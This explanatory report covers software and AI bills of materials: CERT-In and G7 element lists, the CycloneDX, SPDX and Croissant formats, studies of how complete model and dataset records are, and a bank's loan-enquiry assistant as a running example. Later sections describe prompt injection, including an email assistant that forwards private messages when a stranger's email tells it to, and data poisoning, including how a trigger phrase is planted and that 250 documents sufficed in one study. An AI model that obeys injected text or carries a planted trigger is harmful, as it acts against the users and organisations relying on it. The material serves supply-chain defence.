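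Some tools can write VEX documents automatically, but their results vary widely. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025) compares seven of them on 48 containers, which are packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The number of reported flaws ranged from 191 to 18,680. Trivy and Grype, the two most similar tools, overlapped by only 69%. The tools' choice of vulnerability databases was the biggest influence it found on the results. An automatic VEX document is more like another scan than a supplier's considered answer.

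### Lists that go out of date

An SBOM can become outdated when the software changes. If the bank's project file allowed any version of LiteLLM from 1.80 onwards, engineers who rebuilt the assistant on 24 March 2026 could have installed the malicious version without changing any code. An SBOM made the day before would still have listed the harmless version. CERT-In asks for a separate SBOM for each version of a product and a new one whenever any part of the software changes. Organisations can meet this requirement most easily by generating the SBOM automatically with every build.

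Even if the list is still correct, a critical flaw may be discovered in a library that had no known flaws the day before, so the bank needs to check the list against the databases every day. It does not need a new SBOM from the supplier to do this, as long as the old one has the right names and versions.

Of the three tools that Prado and colleagues tested, only cdxgen recorded the stage of development at which it made the SBOM. Someone who later found an SBOM made by either of the other two would not know from the file whether it described the source code or the finished product.

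### Whether a list helps attackers

An SBOM could also help an attacker. If the bank published the exact software versions in its assistant, an attacker could look up their flaws without first probing the bank's systems. An attacker could also use AI to search thousands of published lists and try the flaws it finds. CERT-In's fields add to the risk because they include known vulnerabilities and patch status, which show which flaws the bank has not fixed.

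One reply is that attackers can learn much of this anyway. For open-source software, anyone can run the same generators as the developers, as Bhuiyan and colleagues did for thousands of projects. Attackers can also take apart a program that a company sells to the public. Scanners would give attackers many false alarms too, although an AI agent might be able to test each one with little effort.

This reply is much weaker for software that runs only on a company's own servers. A customer who types a question into the bank's assistant sees the answer but can't easily list the libraries the assistant uses. A leaked SBOM could therefore save an attacker a lot of work, particularly by revealing indirect dependencies.

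The bank can avoid most of this risk by restricting access. CERT-In recommends keeping a public version without sensitive information and a private one for authorised people, with encryption, access rights based on role, and a record of who opens or changes the data. An organisation that stores lists from many suppliers should protect them especially well, because one break-in would expose them all.

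In one chapter, CERT-In suggests that suppliers keep the complete SBOM internally, give customers a tailored version and regularly tell them about vulnerabilities. But in another, it says that all software supplied to government, public sector and essential services organisations must come with a complete SBOM. A bank that received only the tailored version might have to wait for its supplier to check whether the software contains LiteLLM.

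The danger to systems like the bank's is a good reason not to publish their full SBOMs, especially the vulnerability and patch fields, but it is not a good reason to avoid making the lists or to withhold them from customers who agree to keep them confidential. The bank usually has more to gain from a complete list than attackers do, because it has to find every affected copy of a component, while they need only one flaw that works.

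## What an AI bill of materials records about a model

An AIBOM records which model a system uses, who made the model, what data went into it and what its makers know about its limits. CERT-In's 2025 guidelines list 19 elements for an AIBOM, but they include no separate entry for the base model and no hash of the weights. The G7's list of May 2026 covers both. Model publishers often don't provide this information. When researchers generated AIBOMs for 97,940 models on Hugging Face in 2026, only 39% of the AIBOMs named a dataset.

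### Why a software list is not enough

An SBOM works for ordinary software because a component's name and version usually determine what it does. Anyone who installs version 1.80 of a Python library normally gets the same code, and developers can compare it line by line with version 1.81 to see what changed.

A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. If the bank's engineers retrained the loan-enquiry assistant on another thousand customer messages, it might answer some questions differently without any change to its code. The SBOMs for the old and new assistants could be identical. Nobody can tell from the weights how the two versions' behaviour differs, so the bank needs to know what data went into the new version and how it performed in tests.

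*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) calls for the model and the ordinary software to be in one linked record, because the AI parts usually make up a small fraction of a much larger system. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA similarly reasoned in 2023 that SBOMs should include models and the data they depend on, because AI is software.

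### CERT-In's 19 elements

The table below sorts CERT-In's minimum elements into groups and fills them in for the bank's assistant. The groups and the entries are illustrative.

| Group | Element | The bank's entry | Who has the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model name | Loan-enquiry assistant | Bank |
| | Model version | 2.1 | Bank |
| | Model type | Text generation | Bank |
| | Model developer | The bank, using another publisher's base model | Bank |
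| | Licensing | Licences of the base model and libraries | Publishers, if they declared any |
| How it works | Models and algorithms | Design of the base model; method of further training | Publisher for the design; nobody can fully explain how the model reaches an answer |
| | Performance metrics | Share of test questions answered correctly | Bank |
| | Input | Customers' questions, as text | Bank |
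| | Output | Answers, as text | Bank |
| Data | Data source | Customer messages; sources of the base model's data | Bank for the messages; publisher for the rest, if it is willing |
| | Datasets | Name, version, format and limits of each dataset | As above |
| What it runs on | Software dependencies | LiteLLM and other libraries | Bank, using a generator |
| | Hardware | Rented GPUs, storage and memory | Cloud company |
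| Use | Intended usage | Telling applicants which documents to send | Bank |
| | Out-of-scope usage | Approving loans, giving legal advice | Bank |
| | Environmental impact | Energy for training and running the model | Cloud company for the bank's share; probably nobody for the base model |
| Security | Security requirements | Encryption and access controls | Bank and cloud company |
| | Vulnerabilities | Known flaws in the libraries and the model | Scanners, publisher and the bank's own tests |
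| | Attestations | Digital signature for the model or the AIBOM | Bank for its own version; publisher for the base model |

The bank can complete ten of the 19 elements by itself. Most of those describe what the bank uses the assistant for or how well it works, which the engineers already knew. The bank depends at least partly on its suppliers for the other nine, which include most of the elements that would help it find tampering.

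Even the publisher of the base model may not know every answer if it collected its training data from millions of web pages. It is better for the bank to write "unknown" in such an entry than to leave it blank, because a blank could also mean that nobody asked.

Suppliers could interpret CERT-In's wording differently. Under "models and algorithms", for example, CERT-In wants them to document decision-making processes. One supplier might name the type of neural network, while another might write several pages about its tests. CERT-In works through an example of an SBOM but not of an AIBOM, so a buyer who wants comparable lists from two suppliers should specify what each entry must contain.

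CERT-In recommends starting with the most critical or risky models and generating AIBOMs automatically whenever developers train or deploy a new version. Automation would help the bank record version numbers and libraries, but someone would still have to write down what the assistant is not supposed to do.

### What the 2025 table leaves out

CERT-In's table has no separate element for the base model. The bank could mention it under "model developer" or "models and algorithms", but different teams might choose different elements and spell the name differently. If researchers found a hidden trigger in a popular open-weight model, the bank's security team would have to read every AIBOM to find the systems built on it. CERT-In advises organisations to track a model's lineage, meaning its versions, retraining and modifications, but lists this as a best practice rather than a minimum element.

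The table also lacks a hash of the weights, although CERT-In asks for hashes in an SBOM. A hash of each file would let the bank tell an original model from one altered under the same name, like the malicious models found on Hugging Face in November 2026.

The "attestations" element might serve the same purpose, because a signature on the weights would also reveal a change. But CERT-In accepts a signature on either the model or the AIBOM, and a bank that signed only the AIBOM could detect changes to the list but not to the weights. CERT-In's best practices also suggest including the weights, scripts and settings so that others can reproduce the results. Weights often take up many gigabytes, so most organisations would have to include a link and a hash instead.

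The table also has no element for prompts. The bank's engineers would give the assistant a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every customer's question. Deleting the sentence "Never ask for a password" from it could matter more than upgrading a library. Connected tools, such as a program the assistant can use to look up an application, have no element either. The program might be listed among the software dependencies, but that entry would not show that the model can operate it.

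The auditing guidelines of November 2026 fill part of this gap. According to Hindustan Times, an AIBOM for a system in production should cover the models, datasets, prompts, tools and software it relies on, in detail proportionate to the system's complexity and risk. The newspaper's list doesn't include hashes, but the bank would probably need them. Aryan reports in *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* that companies should make training data, configurations, prompts and system changes traceable and independently verifiable. An outsider can hardly verify that a prompt or a set of weights is the approved one without a hash or something similar to compare it with.

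### The CycloneDX and SPDX formats

CERT-In lets organisations use either CycloneDX or SPDX for an AIBOM. Both formats have room for more than its 19 elements. CycloneDX gained its fields for AI in version 1.5, which introduced a "modelCard" section for models and a "data" section for datasets, according to Zhang and colleagues. A short entry for the bank's assistant might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
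  "name": "loan-enquiry-assistant",
  "version": "2.1",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "(64 characters)"}],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "(base model)"}
    ]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "text-generation",
      "datasets": [{"ref": "customer-messages-2026"}]
    },
    "considerations": {
      "technicalLimitations": ["Less accurate on business loans"]
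    }
  }
}
```

The "pedigree" part names the base model in a fixed place, so a program could search thousands of files for it. The "datasets" line points to a separate entry for the customer messages.

SPDX took longer to add AI. A working group began meeting in 2021 and held weekly calls that anyone could join. By May 2024, 92 people had taken part in its 82 meetings, though only 20 of them had attended more than six, according to Rajbahadur and colleagues, several of whom were members. The group considered 103 possible fields, many of them from model cards and datasheets. It accepted only fields that were relevant, that could be represented and that members agreed were necessary. The group chose a short list over a complete one so that people would use it.

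After a year of public consultation, SPDX 3.0 came out on 16 April 2024 with 20 fields for models and 18 for datasets. Only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields are required, so a supplier can produce a valid SPDX file that leaves out most of what a buyer wants to know.

Rajbahadur and colleagues found that the specification could represent 13 of the 14 kinds of information that companies must register under two articles of the EU's AI Act. It could not record who took part in testing. It could also represent all 46 requirements that they extracted from eight studies of how people would use an AIBOM. They did much of this checking themselves, and it showed only that the format has a place for this information, not that suppliers would provide it.

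Their interviews with ten practitioners outside the group are better evidence. The researchers asked what an AIBOM should contain without showing the proposed fields. SPDX 3.0 covered everything the practitioners suggested except configuration and deployment details, which the group had postponed to version 3.1 because they were hard to capture. Prompts and connected tools probably fall under those headings, so SPDX 3.0 and CERT-In's 2025 table have a similar gap.

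A large multinational software company also tried out the fields between June and September 2024. The fields covered every item on the company's internal ethics and legal checklists. But for models from other companies, its team could fill in only 40% of the fields automatically from websites and online services. One engineer at a start-up told the interviewers that documentation is often missing because "we usually deprioritize" it.

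Organisations tend to choose SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing security flaws, according to Rajbahadur and colleagues. The bank would mainly want to find flaws, so it might prefer CycloneDX, but it would still need software that can read SPDX in case a supplier uses it.

### The G7's minimum elements

The G7's cyber agencies first outlined their approach in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, which Germany's agency, BSI, published in June 2025. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group followed with the full list of 50 elements in May 2026. Ten describe the bill of materials itself, such as its author and the tool that made it. Nine cover the AI system as a whole, 13 cover each model and ten cover each dataset. The remaining eight deal with infrastructure, security and performance.

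The G7's list is voluntary, like CERT-In's, but the two differ on several points:

| Subject | CERT-In, 2025 | G7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No separate element; lineage is a best practice | Part of the model description; can also appear as a "derived from" relationship |
| Hash of the weights | None | Separate elements for the hash and the method used to compute it |
| Prompts | None | None |
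| Connected services | None, apart from software dependencies | Covered under "system data flow" |
| Uses to avoid | Separate element | Known weaknesses and limitations, in the model description |
| Known flaws | Listed in the AIBOM | Link to a database |
| Environmental impact | Separate element | None |

The G7's "system data flow" element would be particularly useful to the bank. It shows how information moves between the parts of a system, including any outside services and other AI agents the system communicates with. If the assistant sent customers' questions to a translation service in another country, this element should reveal it, while the bank could complete all of CERT-In's elements without mentioning the service.

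The G7's approach to known flaws also seems better, because a linked database can stay current. Links are riskier where the G7 lets suppliers use them to describe a model's training or the use of customers' data. A supplier could later rewrite or delete the linked documentation, and the bank's signed AIBOM would still appear unchanged. The bank should save a dated copy of every linked document.

The working group discussed adding an element for autonomy, meaning how far a system makes decisions by itself, because it would help organisations judge how much damage a compromised system could do. The group decided against a separate element, noting that countries might deal with autonomy differently, for example through safety rules, but it may return to the question. ANSSI, France's cyber agency, expects its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) to change as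 AI develops.

### How complete AIBOMs are on Hugging Face

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examines how much of this information is available for models on Hugging Face. The researchers collected records of all 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, about 84% of which generate text. They then ran an open-source generator from the OWASP Foundation on each of the models they kept. The generator reads a model's page, settings and model card, and records this information in a CycloneDX file.

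The generator also gives each AIBOM a score out of 100. It scores each of five categories by multiplying the points available by the fraction of fields present.

| Category | Points available | Average share of fields present |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as the model's purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
| Basic identity and licence | 20 | 82% |
| Model card | 30 | 20% |
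| Links to code, papers and other sources | 10 | 68% |

The generator then cuts an AIBOM's score by 10% if two or three critical fields are missing and by 20% if four or more are. It cuts another 5% if at least five important fields are missing. The category averages add up to about 57 points, and the average score after penalties was 54.3.

That score makes the lists look more complete than they are. The 20 points for required fields don't measure how much the list says about the model, because those fields hold details such as the file format and a serial number, which the generator writes itself. The generator can also get the model's name and web address from the page. This helps explain why even the worst AIBOM scored 46.6, though the best scored only 68.7.

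The individual fields are more informative:

| Field | Share of AIBOMs with the field |
|---|---|
| Name, type, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Hyperparameters (technical settings) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use, performance metrics, information about training | 0% |

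Almost every AIBOM had a description, but all except 211 of these descriptions were placeholder text. A buyer who checked only whether the field was filled in would have missed this.

The zeros may be wrong, because model cards exist partly to explain what a model is for, and it is hard to believe that none of 97,940 popular models had a stated use. More likely, the generator failed to recognise the information or put it in another field. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected the results. They checked 100 AIBOMs against the generator's own score reports, which confirmed that they had copied the scores correctly but not that the generator had read the model pages correctly. The figures for licences and datasets are probably more reliable, since Hugging Face has set places for publishers to declare them, though a publisher may declare only one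 of several datasets it used.

A link to a research paper was the best predictor of good documentation. Of the models with a paper, 65% also named a dataset, compared with 35% of the others. The documentation described technical limitations for 49% of models with both a paper and a dataset, and for 7% of models with neither. Researchers may be more used to recording these details, in which case adding a link to a paper would not improve the rest of the documentation.

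Licences were a less consistent sign of good documentation. Models with no licence, dataset or paper had the poorest documentation, and only 3% of them described their limitations. But among models with both a dataset and a paper, 84% of those without a licence described their limitations, compared with 37% of those with one. The unlicensed group contained only 2,216 models, and a few publishers reusing the same template for many models could have produced this result.

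The 269 models with the top score came mostly from well-known families, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Many were copies compressed to run on cheaper hardware. The uploader of a copy may not be the company that made the original, so a high score does not mean that the documentation came from that company.

The sample covers only public models that people download. Private models, and the many Hugging Face models with fewer downloads, may have better or worse documentation. The bank would probably choose a popular model, so the sample is a reasonable guide to the documentation it could expect.

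### Base models and licences

The study is less informative about where models come from. Erfan and colleagues collected the base-model information that publishers had entered on Hugging Face, but the OWASP score gives no points for it. A compressed copy of Llama could get the top score without naming Llama as its base model in a form that a program can search. This is a serious omission in a supply-chain score, because the base model is often a new model's most important component.

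Publishers declare licences more often, but 26,300 of the AIBOMs had none. If the bank used one of those models, it would not know whether it was allowed to use the model commercially or train it further.

A declared licence can also be wrong. For example, a company might release a model for research only, and someone else might compress it and upload the copy under a licence that allows any use. An AIBOM generated from the copy's page would show only the second licence. The bank would have to trace the copy back to the original to discover the restriction, which is easy only if the page names the base model.

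Erfan and colleagues cite earlier research by Pepe and colleagues, who found that models on Hugging Face disclosed little about their licences, training data and biases. Pepe and colleagues also found possible conflicts between the models' licences and those of GitHub projects that used them.

The word "open" causes further confusion, because a publisher may release a model's weights but not its data or training method. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group suggests stating separately whether the weights, architecture, data and training are open. The bank can download and modify an open-weight model, but without the data it cannot check the publisher's account of how the model was made.

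### Models that a company rents over the internet

The bank might instead use a closed model on the provider's servers, as many organisations do, through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another. It would never receive the weights, so it could not compute a hash or inspect the files. CERT-In's November 2026 guidelines cover these systems too, according to Legal 500's *CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026).

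In this case, the bank's AIBOM would contain the provider's name, the model's name and whatever version label the provider uses. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells anyone who cannot access a model's files to enter its hash as "unknown", and to do the same for the version if the provider does not supply one. A provider could send the bank a hash, but the bank would have no file to check it against.

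The version label also may not show that a system has changed. A provider can alter a model without renaming it, as the test in which GPT-4 became much worse at identifying prime numbers suggests. It might also change the safety filters or its own hidden instructions without changing the weights. The bank's AIBOM would then be out of date through no fault of the bank's.

Some providers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which reduces the problem until the provider withdraws that version. The bank can also ask the model the same 200 questions every night and record the share of correct answers. Because a model may word its answers differently each time, the engineers would have to look for changes larger than the normal variation. They could infer from a sudden drop that something had changed, but not what. The test would also be very unlikely to find a hidden trigger, since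 none of the 200 questions would contain it.

For everything else, the bank depends on its contract. Legal 500 advises companies to review what suppliers promise about changes to models, incident warnings, audit rights and subcontractors. The Quint makes a similar recommendation because many deployers cannot inspect external models. A large bank might be able to negotiate these terms, but a small lender may have to accept the provider's standard ones.

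Under the November guidelines, an organisation rates its AI system on eight risk factors, one of which is how well anyone can assess it. According to Legal 500, missing information does not by itself justify a low score. The bank therefore could not rate its assistant as low-risk just because the provider had disclosed no problems.

A closed model has some advantages for the bank. A paid provider can agree to warn the bank about incidents and can repair the model for all its customers at once, while the publisher of a free model usually has no obligations to the bank. But with an open-weight model, the bank decides when to change versions, so this option is much safer if the bank needs to prove months later exactly which model answered a customer.

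### Weaknesses without a CVE number

The "vulnerabilities" element works for an AI system's libraries as it does in an SBOM, but weaknesses in the model itself don't fit well into a system of CVE numbers and patches.

Prompt injection is the clearest example of a weakness that CVE numbers are much less suited to, because nearly all language models share it. Developers can make prompt injection harder, but no patch removes the weakness, because a language model reads its instructions and the user's message as one stream of text. A CVE number can identify a particular product that handles hostile text badly, such as an email assistant that forwards private messages when a stranger's email tells it to.

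CERT-In's definition covers "vulnerabilities or weaknesses", with severity ratings and references to security advisories or CVE numbers. The bank could therefore list prompt injection without a CVE number, but CERT-In doesn't explain how to rate its severity.

The four statuses available in the VEX statements that CERT-In wants from AI suppliers also suit software better than models. "Not affected" would be untrue of almost any language model facing prompt injection, and "fixed" would be an overstatement. "Under investigation" could remain true for years. That leaves "affected", with advice on reducing the risk. If every supplier gave that status for every model, buyers would learn very little from it.

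A hidden trigger is closer to an ordinary flaw because it affects particular files. An advisory could identify those files by their hashes, and the bank could replace the model. "Affected" would then be a useful answer for a buyer if the AIBOM named the base model.

The deployer introduces other weaknesses. Further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour, so the bank's assistant may have problems that the base model does not. The publisher cannot warn the bank about these, so the bank has to test its own version and should not copy the publisher's entry into its AIBOM.

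For weaknesses like these, a description of the tests is more useful than an identifier. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list has separate entries for security measures, including defences against prompt injection, and for measurements of how well a model resists manipulation. The bank could use them to record that 12 of 200 hostile prompts made version 2.1 ignore its instructions in the engineers' test on 3 November, and that the assistant can read a public list of documents but not customers' files.

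The number would be hard to interpret on its own. Another bank might report two successes out of 200 because its prompts were easier to resist, and a skilled attacker might succeed with a prompt that neither bank had tried. A record of what the assistant can access is often more informative.

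## What the lists can show about training data

A dataset entry in an AIBOM records where training data came from, what its makers did to it and who may use it. Many public records of this kind are incomplete or wrong. Researchers and legal experts checked 462 datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use, and could confirm that for only 176. Even an accurate entry would not reveal harmful examples that an attacker had planted in the data. In a 2025 experiment, 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a hidden trigger. Dataset entries are more useful once someone has discovered that a dataset is bad and needs to find the models trained on it.

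### What a dataset entry contains

The bank trained its loan-enquiry assistant on its own customers' messages, so its engineers could write a full entry for that dataset. It might look like this:

| Field | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | customer-messages-2026, version 3 |
| Source | Loan enquiries from the bank's website, with the replies that staff wrote |
| Collection method | Export of all enquiries from January to June 2026 |
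| Size and format | 40,000 exchanges, as text |
| Licence | None; internal use only |
| Personal data | Yes; a program replaced names, phone numbers and account numbers, but may have missed some |
| Processing | Engineers removed duplicates and spam; two contractors corrected 3,000 replies |
| Limitations | Few enquiries about business loans |
| Hash | One for each file |
| Models trained on it | Loan-enquiry assistant, version 2.1 |

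Some of these fields help explain how the assistant behaves. The assistant may be less accurate on business loans because its training data contained few examples of them. If it repeated a customer's account number, the engineers would know to check the program that was supposed to remove such numbers.

CERT-In asks for much less in its two data elements, which cover the type of source, such as proprietary, public or synthetic data, and basic details of each dataset. CERT-In says these details ensure compliance with privacy and licensing rules, but it doesn't ask whether the data includes personal information. The bank could complete both elements in two lines without mentioning that the messages came from customers.

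### SPDX and Croissant

The SPDX format has a set of dataset fields called the dataset profile. Croissant is a separate format that describes only datasets. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, publishes Croissant mainly so that different AI tools can find and load the same data.

| Information | CERT-In, 2025 | SPDX 3.0 | Croissant 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection method | No field | Yes | In an optional extension |
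| Version | Yes | Yes | Recommended |
| Licence | No separate field for data | Two fields | Required |
| Personal data | No field | Yes, with the method of anonymising it | In an optional extension |
| Processing | No field | Yes | Can record each step and who carried it out |
| Hash | No field | Optional | Strongly recommended for datasets with versions |
| Link to models | Same list as the model | "Trained on" and "tested on" links | None |

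SPDX's *Dataset* specification requires two licence fields because a publisher's label may be wrong. The "declared" licence is what the publisher says, and the "concluded" licence is what the list's author believes after checking. A buyer can see where the two differ. But SPDX also accepts "no assertion", so a supplier can fill in both fields without checking anything.

SPDX 3.0 has fields for how a dataset was collected and processed, and separate links for training and test data. Safronov and colleagues are therefore too harsh on this version when they criticise SPDX for treating datasets as static files, with no way to record provenance or to separate training data from test data. They also object that CycloneDX cannot describe relationships between datasets, such as when two are parts of a larger one.

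Croissant can give the most detailed history. Since version 1.1, released in January 2026, it can link a whole dataset, a file or a single record to its source and to the people or software that processed it. If the bank discovered that one account had sent hundreds of suspicious messages, it could use these links to find and remove those messages. Croissant can also carry tags that software can read, such as "Non-Commercial Use". A tag has no effect unless the publisher chose the right one and the user's software checks it, so MLCommons (2026) overstates what the format does by calling it an "active enforcer" of data governance.

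A version number may not identify exactly which data a model was trained on. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) gives the example of a set of stock prices that grows every day. It advises the publisher to keep the same version number when adding prices, and to leave out the hash of any file that is still changing. If the bank treated its messages this way, the same dataset version could be listed for two assistants trained a month apart on different messages. The bank should therefore save a fixed copy of the messages and hash it before each training run. Hashes are also easy to get wrong. The specification's opening example has SHA-256 hashes with 32 characters instead of 64, the same mistake CERT-In made in its sample SBOM.

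About 700,000 datasets now have Croissant metadata, according to MLCommons. Hugging Face and other large sites embed it in their dataset pages and can fill in the fields from whatever the publisher has already written. The figure therefore shows how widely the format has spread, but is weak evidence of how accurate the entries are. Google Research's *Croissant* describes an extension for details such as how people labelled the data, but a site cannot add these if the publisher never wrote them down.

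### Missing and wrong licences

Licences are a good test of how reliable dataset records are, even though a wrong licence doesn't make a model unsafe. Auditors can compare the label with what the dataset's creators wrote.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets that developers use for the later stages of training. The auditors looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, not to the accompanying code. On three websites that list datasets, between 69% and 72% of the datasets had no licence listed. Searching papers, code repositories and dataset pages reduced this to about 30%. Most of the missing licences existed, but nobody had copied them to the listing websites, where a user would look.

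The licences on display were often wrong. These are the auditors' findings for the 462 datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use:

| What the auditors found | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 176 | 38% |
| No licence | 164 | 35% |
| Non-commercial or academic use only | 122 | 26% |

If the bank had picked one of these datasets at random, it would have had about a one in four chance of breaking the creators' terms. Contributors often caused the errors by mistaking a code licence for a data licence. The 26% may be somewhat too high, because the auditors counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Those terms forbid using OpenAI's output to develop competing models, and a bank's assistant would probably not be one. The audit is also three years old, and practice was already changing. Only 12% of the datasets released in 2023 had no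 licence, compared with at least half in the years before 2022.

Even a correct licence label may not be enough to show that reuse is permitted. The popular MIT and Apache licences let anyone reuse a work, but people who redistribute it must include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,015 datasets with labels of this kind and found that 96.5% lacked the full licence text. Among models trained on datasets that had both the text and a notice, only 28% kept the notice. The researchers warn that reuse without the required text and notices may fall outside the licence. A publisher that labelled its dataset "MIT" would probably struggle to persuade a court that it had given no permission, but a company that redistributes the data cannot be sure of that outcome.

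Licence restrictions can also disappear when developers build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that in 35.5% of these cases, the developers dropped restrictive terms and put a permissive licence on the result.

### Information outside the model card

A developer may leave a dataset field blank without hiding anything. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) examined 26 models that can write code, from 10 families. It scored how much each developer disclosed on 20 subjects, including licensing, privacy, consent and workers' pay, from 0 (no mention) to 5 (evidence that an outsider could check, such as a figure or a link).

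The average score was 1.77 when the researchers used only the model cards, and 2.82 when they also followed the cards' links to research papers, dataset pages, code repositories and publishers' own pages. The privacy score rose from 0.77 to 2.58. The consent score rose much less, and for 77% of the models the researchers still found no evidence on whether the people who created the data had agreed to its use.

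Seventeen of the 26 models named no dataset in the field that Hugging Face provides. The rate was similar among the AIBOMs that Erfan and colleagues studied, 61% of which named none. Of the nine models that did name datasets, six had been trained further to follow instructions, and five of those six listed only the data from the later stages. For four of the five, the researchers found the original training data by going back through one to three base models. The bank's engineers should do the same, because the card of the model they downloaded may describe only the later stages of its training.

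Following links can lead to the wrong evidence. The publisher BigCode has one page for both StarCoder and StarCoder2. StarCoder was trained only on code with permissive licences, while StarCoder2's data also included code with no licence. The scoring program counted the description of StarCoder2's data as evidence about StarCoder. Links on the cards of two Qwen models led to pages that now describe a later generation. Xu and colleagues found that such errors barely changed the averages, but the errors could mislead a buyer checking one model.

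A language model did the scoring and gave the same score as human reviewers about 76% of the time. The scores measure disclosure only, so a developer could score 5 on pay by publishing a very low wage. The sample consists of official releases from well-known families, whose documentation is probably better than average.

### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in training data. To create a hidden trigger, an attacker writes documents in which a rare phrase comes just before the behaviour they want. The model learns to produce that behaviour after the phrase and behaves normally otherwise.

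Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because they learn from so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

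With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this did not protect them. The 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of that data, as previously assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

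The result was similar for further training, the stage the bank carries out. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean ones made little difference. The bank could not rely on 40,000 genuine exchanges to cancel the effect of a few hundred planted ones.

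These results may not hold for the leading models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for behaviours that are harder to teach than gibberish. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could get the documents into the training data. In a separate test with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

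At the bank, an outsider could plant questions by sending them through the website, but staff would write the replies. One of the two contractors who corrected replies could plant both a question and its reply. Every field in the dataset entry would still be true, because the exchanges did come from the bank's website and the contractors did correct 3,000 of them. Whoever filled in the entry would not have known about the planted examples. The hash would also match if the engineers computed it after the contractor had finished, because a hash reveals only later changes.

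The bank could still use the entry to decide where to look, because the collection and processing fields show who was able to add or change text and whether anyone screened it. The bank would have reason to check the contractors' replies for unusual repeated phrases, but no evidence that either contractor did anything wrong. CERT-In's two elements would not show the bank where to look.

### Tracing a bad dataset

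Suppose researchers announce that version 2 of a popular public dataset contains a hidden trigger. The bank would look for models whose AIBOM entries list this version, then for models derived from them, and finally for the services that use any of these models. If the entries include hashes, the bank could also find renamed copies of the dataset.

The search would show which models might respond to the trigger. A model trained on the bad dataset may not have learned the trigger, especially if the training included few of the planted examples or was followed by a lot of training on clean data. If the researchers had published the trigger phrase, the bank could test each model with and without it in a few minutes. Otherwise, the bank might have to switch the models off or replace them as a precaution.

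This works only if developers name their data. Jewitt and colleagues could link only 39,942 (26%) of 152,246 models on Hugging Face to a dataset, even after searching the models' ancestors. They could not match 19% of the dataset names to an actual dataset, often because the publisher had written only part of the name. If developers who used a bad dataset disclosed it no more often than other developers disclose theirs, a search for models trained on it would miss most of them. That is why nobody could name every image generator descended from the LAION-5B dataset.

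### Why developers withhold details

Commercial developers often say that their choice of data is a trade secret. OpenAI cited competition, along with safety, when it gave no details of GPT-4's training data in 2023. A competitor could save a lot of money by learning which sources a developer had chosen and in what proportions. Some developers publish their data. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models, but it is a non-profit, and a company that did the same might lose business.

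Legal exposure also discourages developers from documenting their data. Mahari and colleagues named copyright scrutiny as one of two main disincentives, along with the effort of tracing so many sources. A developer that lists a collection of books gives their publishers evidence for a lawsuit. Copyright holders reply that this is why they need the list, since they cannot enforce their rights without knowing who used their work. The law is also unsettled, so a developer may not know whether it has broken it. In 2025 one American court accepted Meta's use of books for training as fair use, while another rejected the same defence from Ross Intelligence, which had copied legal material from Thomson Reuters.

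Privacy is a good reason not to publish training data such as the bank's customer messages, but a much weaker reason to withhold a description of the data, because the bank's entry reveals nothing about any particular customer. Security is a somewhat better reason to withhold a description, since attackers could use a list of the websites a developer regularly collects text from to decide where to plant documents.

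One compromise is a public summary of the training data, which the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including free ones, to publish. The European Commission's July 2025 template asks them to name large public datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. The bank could use such a summary to check whether its base model was trained on a well-known dataset later found to be bad. The summary would help much less if the 250 documents came from a small website, which would probably fall outside the top 10%.

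A developer could also disclose the full list confidentially, to a regulator or to customers who agree to keep it secret. This would work better for security than for copyright, because a bank can trace a bad dataset without making the list public, while authors need to know who used their books. Large customers could negotiate for this disclosure, but users who download a free model have no contract in which to require it.

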